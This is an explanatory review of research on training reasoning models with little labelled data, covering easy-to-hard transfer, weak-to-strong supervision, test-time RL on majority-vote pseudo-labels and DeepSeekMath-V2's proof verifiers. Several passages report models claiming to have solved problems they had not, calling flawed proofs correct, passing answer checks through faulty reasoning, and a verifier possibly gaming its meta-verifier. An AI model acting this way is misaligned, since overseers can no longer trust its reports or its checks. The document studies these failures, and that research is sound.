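*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on easy questions helps models answer hard ones, using school science, high-school and college STEM subjects, general-knowledge trivia and GSM8K. It used seven measures of hardness: school grade, expert rating, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length, number of reasoning steps, and how badly small language models did. In the STEM subjects, for example, high-school questions counted as easy and college questions as hard. In GSM8K, easy problems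 took two or three steps and hard ones took six to eleven.

The team gave Llama-2-70B either easy or hard examples and tested it only on hard questions. It put eight or ten examples in the prompt, or trained on 160. The team then calculated

supervision gap recovered = (accuracy after easy examples − accuracy with none) ÷ (accuracy after hard examples − accuracy with none)

If a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% after hard ones and 58% after easy ones, the easy examples have achieved 80% of the gain from hard ones. The usual figure was between 70% and 100%. But the comparison used only a few hard examples, and a long training run on hard questions might have achieved much more. Hase and colleagues think the easy examples mostly drew out knowledge the model already had.

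Easy questions can also be better value for money, even if each is slightly less useful than a hard one. Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, so 320 easy questions cost the same as 160 hard ones. For the same money, the easy questions gave better results on hard tests more often than not. Hard labels also contain more errors. Experts answer at most about 72% of GPQA's graduate-level science questions correctly. When the team gave hard labels twice the error rate of easy ones, easy questions were the better choice in the STEM subjects once at least 10% of the easy labels were wrong. For these cost and error experiments, the team trained only a small classifier to choose among given answers, so the results don't show that the same trade-off holds for reinforcement learning.

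### Reward models trained on easier problems

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to reward models. MATH sorts its problems into five difficulty levels. The team used solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. A 34-billion-parameter solver scored 32.2% on MATH-500 when trained on the easy solutions, compared with 35.4% when trained on solutions at every level.

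Sun and colleagues expected a reward model to generalize from easy problems to hard ones better than a model that produces solutions, because judging a solution can be easier than producing one. For instance, checking a proposed root of a polynomial takes one substitution, which is easier than finding the root. A long solution can also be checked one step at a time, and a single step in a level 5 problem may be no harder to check than one in a level 3 problem.

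Their reward models did help to choose among answers. The team used *weighted voting*, which adds up the reward model's scores for all solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on MATH-500, and weighted voting's advantage over a simple majority vote was larger on the hard problems. In programming, a reward model trained only on introductory problems also helped, raising the share of interview-level problems solved from 3.3% to 10.7% by picking the best of 16 programs.

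The results were much weaker when the reward model supplied rewards for reinforcement learning. The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model that had first learned from PRM800K solutions to problems at levels 1 to 3.

| Reinforcement learning | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| Easy questions, with an answer key | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| All questions, with easy answers and the reward model | 45.4% | 14.9% |

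The overall scores imply that about 262 of the 500 test problems were hard. The model therefore went from solving about 32 of them to about 39, and only two of the extra seven came from adding the reward model and the hard questions. Starting from better solutions, the method reached 34.0% overall, which Sun and colleagues compare with the 33.0% that Math-Shepherd reached using problems at all levels. But the two projects started from different models, and the gain on hard problems was again only about three.

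Later work gives this approach partial support. The Qwen team's reward model trained on PRM800K, whose problems all come from MATH, was the best of its group at finding errors in Olympiad solutions. But it did worse on those solutions than on MATH solutions, and other verifiers also lose accuracy on hard questions. Judging solutions therefore gets harder as problems do, though it may remain easier than solving them.

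### Weak labels for a stronger model

Sun and colleagues assumed that the easy labels were right. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when the labels come from a supervisor that knows less than its student. They used a small model as the supervisor, to stand in for people supervising models more capable than themselves.

They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned a large model on those labels. To find out how well the large model could have done, they also fine-tuned a copy on correct labels. Their measure was

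performance gap recovered = (large model with weak labels − small model) ÷ (large model with correct labels − small model)

If the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 70% when trained on weak labels and 80% when trained on correct ones, the weak labels have recovered half the gap. The results varied widely by task.

| Task | Performance gap recovered |
| --- | --- |
| 22 language classification tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
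| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% |

One possible reason a student can beat its supervisor is that the two models have learned different things, so the student can combine its own knowledge with the supervisor's. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explores this explanation. Burns and colleagues also found that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. To discourage such copying, they changed the training target to a mixture of the weak label and the student's own confident prediction. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this change raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

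The preference task is the most relevant here because developers train chatbot reward models on this task, and it had the worst results. First training the model on the conversations without the preference labels added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Stopping training at the best moment brought the total to 30–40%, but finding that moment required correct labels. Judging which chatbot reply people prefer differs from judging whether a proof or calculation is correct, so reward models for reasoning might do better or worse.

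*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) shows how much a supervisor's errors can lower the score of a stronger model that learns from its worked solutions. With Gemma-2B as the supervisor, the student scored 29.0%. It scored 46.4% when the researchers used an answer key to remove every solution with a wrong final answer, and 42.9% when they selected solutions with their own method, which needs no key. With Mistral-7B, a better supervisor, the three scores were 61.3%, 67.6% and 66.0%. Selecting solutions without a key therefore achieved most of the gain from filtering with one, although these supervisors already got many answers right.

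### Training on one question

A result from April 2025 makes the shortage of questions seem almost irrelevant. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single question about wind pressure on a sail. They copied the question 128 times to fill a batch and generated eight rollouts for each copy. The model's score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 72.8%. Training on a question about a circle instead raised the score to 73.6%, the same as training on a set of 1,209 questions that included the circle question.

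The stored answer to the sail question, 12.8, was slightly wrong because the cube root of 2,048 is closer to 12.7. Before training, the model gave 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%, so it could already solve the problem.

Much of the improvement came from how the model presented its answers. At the start, it put its answer in the required box in only 60% of its MATH-500 responses, and it often ended by repeating itself. Rewarding it only for using the box brought its MATH-500 score to about 65%. Rewarding it for matching the stored answer to the sail question added another 7.4 points on MATH-500 and an average of 5.8 points across six benchmarks.

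Even those extra points may reflect ability the model already had, since one solved problem about a sail can't teach much geometry or number theory. Wang and colleagues put the sail question and a model-written solution in the prompt of the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without training it. Its score rose from 51.0% to 75.4%, close to the 79.2% it reached after training on the question.

The choice of question still mattered. Training the smaller model on a question it almost never answered correctly raised its MATH-500 score by only 9 points. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 5 points from the sail question, though it gained even less from the full set of 1,209 questions. The usual doubts about Qwen models and MATH-500 also apply. The experiment shows that a little training can bring out ability a model already has, but it gives little reason to think that training on one question can keep improving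 its reasoning after that.

### Where transfer holds and where it fails

Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that transfer works best when a harder problem is a longer version of a familiar one. *OMEGA* (2025) generated maths problems at graded levels of complexity and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on levels 1 and 2 only. In Zebra Logic, a type of deduction puzzle, accuracy rose by 61 points at the training levels and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. *OMEGA* attributes the difference partly to how much geometry the model had seen before, but doesn't test this.

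*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for planning problems. Training on 802 simpler cases improved results on more complex ones, and the gains carried over better with GRPO than with the other methods. But when the same procedure appeared in a different representation, transfer was close to zero or negative, so most of what the model learned seems to have been tied to the form of the problem.

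Easy questions can also be necessary for learning hard ones. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a model trained only on the hardest version of a task failed to learn it. When training included simple cases, on which the model could earn some reward, it did well on the hardest version, even if it had seen no examples that hard. Training on only very simple cases also failed, so the model needed cases of intermediate difficulty.

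Other tests found less transfer from easy questions to hard ones. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) trained a separate model on each of five difficulty levels. Models trained on the two hardest levels also did well on easy problems, but those trained on easy problems didn't improve in the same way on hard ones.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, questioned how earlier studies had defined hardness. They took the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks and fitted a formula from educational testing:

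probability of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(model's ability − question's difficulty))

A question's difficulty is then the ability level at which a model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. These values were only weakly related to most human measures of difficulty. In MATH, for example, the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of −0.08 with difficulty for models. Some of the transfer in earlier studies may therefore have been between questions that were about equally hard for the model. That can't explain all of it, since Llama-2-70B did worse on questions that were harder by each of the human measures Hase and colleagues used.

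Kordi and colleagues divided each benchmark into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Transfer weakened as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes a model did worse than before training. They used supervised fine-tuning, which transferred less well than reinforcement learning in the planning tests and may do so here too.

Another option is to make the hard questions easier. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrites them in simpler formats, so that a model that had never solved them can produce some correct solutions. Training on those solutions also improved performance on the original versions, and formats that left the model more to write helped most. But the method needs known answers to identify correct solutions, so it addresses the lack of a training signal but not the lack of labels.

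### How hard the hard questions were

The "easy" and "hard" questions in these studies are usually close in difficulty. Levels 3 and 5 of MATH come from the same kind of competition, and *OMEGA*'s figures are for models trained on levels 1 and 2 and tested on level 3. Transfer weakened across the widest gap that Hase and colleagues tested, from third-grade science to college STEM questions. Third-grade examples recovered 57% of the supervision gap, compared with 74% for eighth-grade examples. Burns and colleagues trained models on chess puzzles that people find easy. The models improved on puzzles overall, but did no better on hard ones than they had without any training.

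People could also answer all of these hard questions, and the models' training text probably often included the answers or similar problems. Burns and colleagues warn that this may have made the ability unusually easy to draw out. Sun and colleagues had much harder problems in mind, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous list of open problems in mathematics. A problem that no expert can solve may need a new method, whereas most of the tests above measure how well a model extends an old one. In an example from *OMEGA*, a model can learn to solve cubic equations by trying a list of possible fractions, but that method won't solve x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, which needs a substitution that reduces it to a quadratic.

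Questions that are easy for people stop being useful for reinforcement learning once a model has mastered them, even if their labels are cheap and accurate. The starting model in *OMEGA* got the "easy" problems wrong more than half the time, so it had not mastered them. A reward model could still learn from marked solutions to questions that the reasoner has mastered, and then score attempts at harder ones. This makes it the more promising route, but in Sun and colleagues' reinforcement learning it led to only about two more hard problems being solved.

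A developer who trains only on easy questions still needs some reliable answers to hard ones to test whether the training carries over. Testing would require far fewer of these answers than training on hard questions, since Sun and colleagues tested their models on about 262 hard problems, whereas training sets contain thousands. But the answers needed for testing are the most difficult to label. Yang and colleagues point out that when tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty, the people judging the answers may need a model's help to find errors.

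## Test-time reinforcement learning, with the model's own majority vote as the label

When nobody has answered a question, a developer can have the model answer it many times and treat the most common answer as correct. Researchers call a label made this way, with no outside check, a *pseudo-label*. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training method that uses these labels. The method is called test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test's own questions, without their answers.

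For each question, the model writes 64 solutions. A program finds the most frequent final answer, gives a reward of 1 to every solution that reached it, and gives 0 to the rest. GRPO updates the model on 32 of the 64 solutions. When the question comes up again, the updated model votes afresh. The team trained on each benchmark separately, going through the 30 problems of AIME 2024 80 times and the 500 problems of MATH-500 ten times. The table shows accuracy with a single attempt before and after training. (AMC is another set of US competition problems.)

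| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

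Much of the gain on MATH-500 probably has little to do with learning new mathematics. The smallest model did almost exactly as well after training on the single question about a sail, and much of that gain came from putting its answer in the required box. Majority voting also rewards boxing the answer, because a solution with no readable answer can't match the majority. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the average solution also shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, which suggests that the model had stopped rambling. The AIME gains are harder to explain this way. An 8-billion-parameter Llama already trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's solutions rose from 51.7% to 69.2%.

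### Beating the vote it learns from

A model trained on its own majority vote can become more accurate than the vote it started with, which would seem to be the limit if the votes stayed fixed. On AMC, the 1.5-billion-parameter model finished more than 20 points above the accuracy of its own starting vote over 16 answers. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model did nearly as well as when Zuo and colleagues trained it on the true answers.

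This can happen because the votes improve during training. Suppose 20% of the samples for a question give the right answer and 30% give the same wrong one. Training on other questions, where the vote is right, may make the model's algebra more reliable and raise the right answer's share to 35%. The majority vote on this question is then correct, so training on it helps too.

TTRL doesn't always beat a majority vote taken without training. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) report that such a vote over 16 answers scored 19.2% on AIME 2024, 49.4% on AMC and 65.0% on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after TTRL beat the vote only on MATH-500. The two teams presumably ran the vote differently, since their AMC results differ.

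Zuo and colleagues also argue that wrong votes do less harm than one would expect. Early in training on AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model's majority vote was right for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up just 16.6% of them, so even when the vote was wrong, most of the other wrong answers differed from it and correctly received a reward of 0.

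That 92% is misleading because when the vote is wrong, every right solution gets a reward of 0. The false-negative rate is then 100%, and J, which measures how well rewards separate right from wrong solutions, can't be above zero. Suppose 5% of samples give the right answer, 15% give the same wrong answer, and the rest are scattered among other wrong answers. Then 80% of the rewards are correct, but J is about −0.16. Scattered answers limit the damage, but the model has to learn from questions where the vote is right.

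### When the commonest answer is wrong

Suppose 30% of the sampled solutions to a question give the right answer, 40% give the same wrong answer, and the other 30% are scattered among other answers. This would be an excellent training question with an answer key, but a majority vote rewards the wrong 40%. GRPO's formula then gives each of those solutions an advantage of about +1.22 and every other solution, including the right ones, about −0.82.

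How far the shares move depends on the size of the update. If each update multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by 1.5 and shrinks the others in proportion, they change as follows:

| Updates | Right answer | Commonest wrong answer | Other answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 5 | 8% | 84% | 8% |
| 10 | 1% | 97% | 1% |

Each update makes the next vote more lopsided, so the error becomes harder to reverse. If the right answer had started with the 40% share, the same updates would have raised it to 97%.

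Drawing more samples doesn't help here. With 16 samples, the right answer still wins the vote about 31% of the time by luck, counting a tie as half a win. With 64 samples it wins about 17% of the time, and with 256 about 3%. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version for questions with two possible answers. If the model gives the right one with probability ρ, the chance that a vote over m samples misses the model's favourite is at most

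e^(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

This shrinks quickly as m grows, but the favourite is the right answer only if ρ is above one half. In the AMC runs, increasing the number of samples from 16 to 64 made the labels and the training steadier, as the formula predicts.

Taking more samples makes the majority vote more accurate when the model's mistakes are scattered across many different answers, but not when the model keeps making the same mistake. If the model gives the right answer in 10% of samples and no single wrong answer in more than 4%, a large enough vote will pick the right answer, even though the question is hard.

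### What happened on hard questions

Models often repeat the same mistake on hard questions, which can make the majority vote wrong. Across MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024, Liao and colleagues found that the share of wrong majority votes rose sharply with difficulty. Zuo and colleagues found that 37% of the votes on AIME were correct, so 63% of the labels were false. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, it gained 45.4 points on level 1 and 16.8 on level 5.

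In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual questions through training. In one run, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500. On the questions that the model ended up getting wrong, the right answer won about 58% of the early votes and almost none in the last third of training. Right answers made up 41.1% of the samples while the votes were still changing from step to step, and 3.3% after the votes settled.

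The team called a question *degraded* if the model at first answered it correctly at least half the time and its accuracy then fell by more than 20 percentage points. They called a question *learned* if accuracy rose from under 15% to at least 50%. For Llama, 53.8% of MATH-500 questions were degraded and 0.2% were learned. The figures were 13.8% and 0.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 0.8% and 0.4% for Qwen3-4B, which reliably answered about three-quarters of the questions from the start.

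These definitions exaggerate the contrast, because a question that improves from 20% to 90% doesn't count as learned. The Llama figures are also hard to reconcile with the model's score, which rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The questions that degraded lost 63 points on average, which alone would lower the score by about 34 points, and few other questions improved. The reported score may come from an earlier point in training. The direction of the finding is plausible, but the 53.8% figure needs confirmation.

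Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, where the model's majority votes were nearly all wrong at the start. During training, the average share of solutions agreeing with the vote rose to almost 100%, while accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. The near-unanimity matters more than the small drop in accuracy, because a developer without an answer key would have taken it as a sign that the model had mastered the problems.

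That run was one of the worst. Wang and colleagues tested five models on six benchmarks and scored each at the end of a fixed training period, so early gains that later disappeared did not count. TTRL improved on the starting model in 23 of the 30 combinations, collapsed in three and lowered accuracy in four. The largest measured loss was on the maths questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, where the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 39.5% to 10.9%.

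In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues, a team that includes TTRL's first author, found the same rise and fall with every reward they tried that came from the model itself. The timing depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness, and much less on engineering choices. They conclude that such rewards sharpen preferences the model already has. Training on small sets of questions avoided collapse, even when all the initial votes were wrong. That makes TTRL safer for adapting a model to a few questions than for long training on many, although the AIME 2025 run collapsed with only 30 questions.

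### Confidence as the reward

Some methods replace the vote with a measure of the model's confidence. One called RENT uses

reward = −(average entropy of the model's next-word predictions)

*Entropy* measures how uncertain the model is about the next word. It is about 0.69 if the model is evenly split between two words and 0.06 if it gives one of them 99%. Solutions with lower entropy get a higher reward. Other versions reward the probability of the whole text, or the gap in probability between the two most likely choices for each word of the answer. Like the random rewards that raised some Qwen scores, these rewards contain no outside information about which answers are right.

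RENT doesn't require short final answers that can be counted, so in principle it works for more kinds of question than voting does. But it was much less reliable than voting in Wang and colleagues' tests, improving on the starting model in only seven of the 30 combinations and collapsing in 11. One likely reason is that a single solution can earn a confidence reward through predictable wording, while a vote requires separate solutions to reach the same answer.

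### Votes on invented questions

In R-Zero, a 2025 system, one model (the challenger) writes questions and another (the solver) answers them. The solver's majority answer becomes the label. According to He and colleagues, the challenger earns the most reward when the solver's confidence is near 50%, and loses reward for repeating itself. As the solver improves, the challenger has to find harder questions. *LongZero* (2026) lists extensions of this kind of self-play to games and agents.

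The scheme supplies both questions and labels, but its aims of varied rewards and reliable labels conflict. Rewards vary most when about half the solver's answers match the majority label, which means the other half contradict it. The challenger gets the same reward whether the solver is right half the time or makes the same mistake half the time. An invented question may also have no valid answer. Absolute Zero, by contrast, gets its labels by running code, so its tasks can get harder without the labels becoming less reliable.

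### Repairs inside the model

Several papers modify majority voting to get more information from the model's own answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a majority vote discards any information the minority answers could provide. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) uses the majority answer as a label only when agreement is strong, and also marks some answers as wrong to narrow the search.

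In *TTVS*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) have the model reword each question and vote across the versions. This should help when a wrong answer comes from misreading a phrase, but it won't correct a mistaken belief about mathematics. Their method raised Qwen3-4B's average on four benchmarks to 61.5%, compared with 54.0% for TTRL. Co-Reward, an older method that also votes across rewordings, beat TTRL in only two of Wang and colleagues' 30 combinations. Bai and colleagues also report beating models trained on large labelled sets, but those models, unlike theirs, hadn't trained on the test questions.

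Lin and colleagues track how often the majority answer to each question changes. Their method weakens updates while that answer is unstable, gives a small reward to strong minority answers, and often skips questions whose vote was once contested but has since settled. It cut the share of MATH-500 questions on which Llama got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%, though these figures appear to include milder declines. The method works best when the model starts with 30–70% accuracy, and does little when accuracy is near zero because there are few right answers to protect. Its settings need tuning for each dataset, and tuning them well would require some labelled questions.

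Wang and colleagues' own method also makes smaller updates when a vote is close. It matched or beat the best rival in 24 of the 30 combinations but still collapsed on AIME 2025 with two models. None of these repairs uses outside evidence about a particular answer, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a method generally can't detect a confident wrong majority without it.

### Checking the vote with code

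Liao and colleagues add some outside evidence to the majority vote. A language model reads each solution, writes a short Python program to recompute the answer from the question, and runs it. If the result matches the solution's answer, that solution counts as several votes, usually five, instead of one.

In the earlier example, 64 samples would contain about 19 right answers and 26 copies of the most common wrong one. Each confirmation adds four votes, so the right answer wins if the program confirms at least two more right solutions than wrong ones. Even a fairly unreliable check can overturn a wrong majority, as long as it favours the right answer.

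The method beat TTRL in all 15 comparisons across models and benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. Part of the gain came from having a second model check the solutions, since accuracy on AIME was 18.3% even when that model didn't run code. When the model in training checked its own solutions with code, it reached 16.7%.

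Running code gets the arithmetic right, but the evidence can still be wrong because a language model decides what to compute. The 1.5-billion-parameter checker judged only 73.2% of solutions correctly. Giving confirmed solutions extra weight in the vote worked better than counting only those solutions. Training with a 0.5-billion-parameter checker worked less well than training with plain majority voting, partly because the checker often copied the proposed answer into its program and printed it.

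The check also changed a smaller share of labels on the harder benchmarks. It changed 12.9% on MATH-500 but 5.4% on AIME 2024, even though false majorities are more common on AIME. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 5.4% is fewer than two problems.

Outside evidence helped most on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The checker translated each puzzle into formal constraints, and the Z3 solver tested them. This raised accuracy from 52.1% to 78.5%, while TTRL alone lowered it to 48.6%. But a solver could have produced a conventional answer key for such puzzles from the start.

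### Which questions a vote can label

Majority votes are most reliable on questions the model usually gets right, where labels are least useful. If the model answers correctly 90% of the time, the vote will almost certainly be right, but the model has little left to learn. At a pass rate of 2%, near the minimum that several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted, 64 samples contain only one or two right answers on average, so a wrong answer that appears three times will usually outvote the right one.

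Majority voting can save labelling work on questions where the model is often wrong but rarely repeats the same mistake. A developer can't identify those questions from agreement alone, because the model's answers can also agree when they are wrong. The votes could still help a developer allocate human labelling, with people answering the questions on which the model's answers differ and spot-checking those on which they all agree.

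## DeepSeekMath-V2 and the marking of proofs

Majority votes and answer keys need a short final answer that a program can compare, and many proofs have none. If a problem asks for a proof that there are infinitely many primes, every attempt ends with the same statement, and only the argument separates good attempts from bad ones. That is why R1's training and collections such as Big-Math left proofs out.

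Even when a problem has a final answer, a model can reach it through bad reasoning, as in many of the ProcessBench solutions and the olympiad cases described in *Right Is Not Enough* (2025). *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) found that two faulty methods, generalising from a few examples and trial and error, were more common in solutions that included a final answer. A model can often guess a formula from the first few cases, and the guess will pass a check against the answer key.

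Rewarding right answers doesn't reliably improve the reasoning behind them. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 Reasoning Gym tasks. They cut the model's written reasoning short to measure how much its answer depended on it. They also tested whether another model, given only the reasoning, reached the same answer as when it could see the question too. The first measure fell on 19 tasks during training and the second on 17. Where both ended very low, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well as training it to reason first. Small models can solve many of these puzzles without writing anything down, so the effect may be weaker on olympiad problems.

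Early reasoning models were also poor at judging their own proofs. When *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested them on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, they almost always claimed to have solved the problems, whether or not they had.

### Training a model to mark proofs

In November 2025, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, described a way to turn a limited stock of expert marks into a growing supply. They collected 17,503 problems from the contest pages of Art of Problem Solving, favouring olympiads, team selection tests and recent problems that ask for a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds. Mathematicians then marked a random sample on a three-point scale:

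- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap

The team used these marks to train a verifier, a language model that reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives a score. It works without a reference solution. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier earns

score reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

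A verifier that gives 1 to a proof the expert scored 0.5 therefore earns 0.5.

Like a mark from an answer key, this reward can be earned through faulty reasoning. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and the expert scores it 0. A verifier that misses this error but objects to a correct step also scores the proof 0 and earns the full reward.

To prevent this, experts also marked a set of the verifier's analyses, and the team trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to predict those marks. It checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's score reward is multiplied by the meta-verifier's mark, so an invented fault can reduce the reward to zero. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier measured that quality, and the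 verifier had been trained to get high marks from it, so part of the rise may not reflect better analyses.

A later project offers some independent support. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one verifier on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and reasons, using experts' notes to judge the reasons. The second rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for the first, and accepted about as many valid ones. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference is a handful of proofs at most.

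DeepSeek next used its verifier to supply the rewards for training a *prover*, the model that writes the proofs. The prover also had to mark its own work, because the team had found that a model asked to write and judge a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when the verifier easily found errors. Its reward was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-marking score

The self-marking score is high only if the prover's mark matches the verifier's and the prover's analysis is sound. A prover that writes a worthless proof gets 0.24 if it correctly explains the fault and nothing if it marks the proof as perfect. For a proof worth 0.5, it gets 0.62 for an accurate assessment and at most 0.50 for marking the proof as perfect.

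### Labels without human markers

As the prover improved, its errors became subtler and took experts longer to find. Shao and colleagues noticed that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, and that repeated analyses are more likely to catch a real fault. They built an automatic labelling rule on these two observations:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier makes m assessments, and a majority of them must confirm it.
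3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis has a confirmed fault, the proof gets 1.
5. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to experts.

Suppose n = 8, m = 5 and k = 2. Five analyses find nothing wrong, one gives 0.5 for a missing detail, and two give 0 because the proof divides by a quantity that could be zero. The meta-verifier confirms the division error by 5 to 0 for one of those two analyses and 4 to 1 for the other, so the label is 0. A majority vote among the eight analyses would have given 1. If the meta-verifier had confirmed only one of the two, the proof would have gone to an expert or been thrown away.

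The rule's reliability depends on how often a single analysis finds the fault. The table is for the case where k = 2, the proof has only one fault, and the meta-verifier confirms that fault whenever an analysis finds it.

| Chance that one analysis spots the fault | Number of analyses | Labelled faulty | Discarded or sent to experts | Wrongly labelled complete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 8 | 19% | 38% | 43% |
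| 10% | 64 | 99% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 64 | 13% | 34% | 53% |

More analyses solve the problem for a fault that the verifier sometimes notices. They help much less with one it almost never notices.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human marking entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figures.

### Who marked the results

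Experts marked some of the finished model's proofs, and DeepSeek's own verifier marked the others.

| Test | Marked by | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | Experts | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Experts | 4 of 6 solved, with partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024, a North American undergraduate competition | Experts | 118 of 120 points (best human score: 90) |
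| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Experts | 99.0% on the basic half, 61.9% on the advanced half |
| 91 problems at the level of China's national high-school league | Own verifier | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects |
| 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO | Own verifier | Scores rose with more rounds of revision |

The expert-marked results are strong evidence that a trained verifier can guide a prover to real proofs. For the three competitions, the system started with 64 proofs of each problem, analysed each proof 64 times and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. It stopped early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. The proofs of fully solved problems all passed this test, and on the other problems the prover usually identified real faults in its own work. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini is much weaker evidence, because only DeepSeek's prover had been trained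 to earn high scores from the verifier that marked the proofs.

A re-marking by NVIDIA shows how much the result depends on the way marks are combined. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had another DeepSeek model mark each proof 64 times on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench. The average was 73.8, about 12 points above the 61.9 from human experts, so averaging can give far too high a score even with 64 markings. When the team counted a proof as 0 if any marking gave it 0, the result fell to 57.7. They chose this rule after comparing the scores with the human ones, so the closer match isn't an independent test of it.

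### Faults that the verifier and prover share

DeepSeek describes a cycle in which a better prover writes proofs that are harder to judge, and labels for these proofs improve the verifier. The meta-verifier checks only the faults that the verifier reports, so it protects against invented faults but not overlooked ones. The main risk is that every analysis of a proof misses a fault. The proof then gets a label of 1, the next verifier learns to accept it, and the prover gets full reward for writing more like it. Systematic false positives like this did the most damage in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

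The two models could easily share such faults, because in each round the prover starts from the verifier's weights, and the next verifier starts from a model that combines both skills. If that model has learned the conditions of a theorem incorrectly, the prover may misuse the theorem and the verifier may approve the proof. The competition results suggest this hadn't become a serious problem by the end of training, but two rounds without human marks are a short test. The cycle also produces new proofs but no new problems, so it can still run out of questions at the right difficulty.

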